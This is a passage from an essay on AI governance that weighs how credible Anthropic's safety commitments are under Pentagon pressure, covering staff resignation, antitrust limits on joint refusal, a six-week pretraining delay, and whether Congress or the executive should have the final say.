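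Staff can punish a broken promise by leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that, as Hegseth's deadline approached, some commentators expected at least a few employees to resign if Anthropic gave in. The threat is credible because managers know other developers would hire these employees. But people can't resign over an order they haven't heard of, and the government has power over some of the employees who might resign. Immigration officials approved 219 of Anthropic's skilled-worker visa beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman. A worker on such a visa who resigns normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period.

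Promises also protect the public poorly if only one company makes them. Within a day of Hegseth's post, OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). OpenAI said its contract also guarded against both disputed uses, though it accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes. If eight suppliers each had an independent 90% chance of refusing a demand, the chance that all eight would refuse would be only 43%.

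Developers could improve those odds by agreeing in advance to refuse together, but antitrust law makes that risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had broken the law by jointly refusing to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. Developers who refused for safety reasons would have a better defence than the lawyers did, but they would still be competitors agreeing not to sell. The White House Accord avoids this problem because the government arranged it, but that also makes it unlikely to commit companies to refusing any government demand.

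Companies can also copy each other without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Defence officials apparently took this kind of influence seriously. Axios reports that they believed Amodei's February statement was partly aimed at engineers in rival companies, and feared it would make those companies harder to work with.

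### The refusal and the training delay as evidence

The February refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would accept large losses to keep two particular restrictions. The contract was small, but Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Anthropic's investors disagreed about how much damage the dispute could do, and Andy Jassy, whose company Amazon is one of the largest investors, declined to take Anthropic's side when he met Hegseth, according to Fortune (2026).

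The refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep its other promises. During the negotiations, the company had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military use. It also refused publicly and gained goodwill from many of its staff and customers. Defying a secret order would earn no such goodwill. Hegseth never issued the DPA order he had threatened, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have defied it. Its immediate compliance with the export letter in June suggests that it would have obeyed and argued afterwards.

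On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

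A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share-offering filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay is a modest but real exception. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic was also taking other costly steps, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

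Outsiders can't easily check when the training would otherwise have begun, though the outside evaluators Anthropic has started to embed in the company, with access similar to an employee's, may be able to. Even a fully verified delay would show only that Anthropic can resist pressure from its competitors for six weeks. No official had told it to train faster, so the delay didn't test whether it could hold back against its own government's wishes.

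### Who should have the last word

Many people would say that the state ought to be able to override a company's promises. Voters can remove a president and a Congress but not Anthropic's co-founders. Military commanders see intelligence that a software company does not, and they have to answer for lives lost when equipment fails. Amodei himself accepted in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If existing law permits a kind of surveillance that most people dislike, they can ask their representatives to ban it, which is fairer than leaving the choice to whoever owns the best model.

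The argument is even stronger when the company is reckless. Any legal or technical device that stops a government from overriding a careful developer's promise could also stop it from shutting down a careless developer's dangerous model. People who worry about advanced AI usually want the state to be able to halt any developer in the country, so they can hardly expect it to be powerless when a developer they trust refuses its orders.

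Rozenshtein thinks the choice of values for military AI is too important to leave to the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, and wants Congress to write the rules instead. A new statute would follow public debate, apply to every supplier and bind the president.

But Congress has not written such rules, and an executive can act in the meantime, as Hegseth did in February. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit when the law is old. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy many kinds of personal data that they would need a warrant to demand, and a model can combine the data far faster than any team of analysts. Voters can't hold officials to account for a surveillance programme like this if it is classified.

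Anthropic's refusal also took no power away from voters, because it didn't stop the Pentagon from buying from other suppliers. If every capable developer refused together, the companies would have a veto over military policy, and the democratic objection would be much harder to answer.

On balance, elected legislators should have the final say, but an official acting under an old and vague statute has a much weaker claim to it. A developer can promise to keep its restrictions until Congress passes a law overriding them without placing itself above democracy, because it is leaving the decision to the body that is supposed to make it.

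Some promises would become stronger if Congress turned them into law. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. A company that has only promised to meet a safety condition can drop it, and an official can press the company to do so. If the condition were in a statute, the company would have to meet it and the official would need Congress to change it. Congress could also make it easier for officials to stop a release than to demand a model with fewer safeguards, because they can usually lift a mistaken delay but can't recall a model once someone has copied it.
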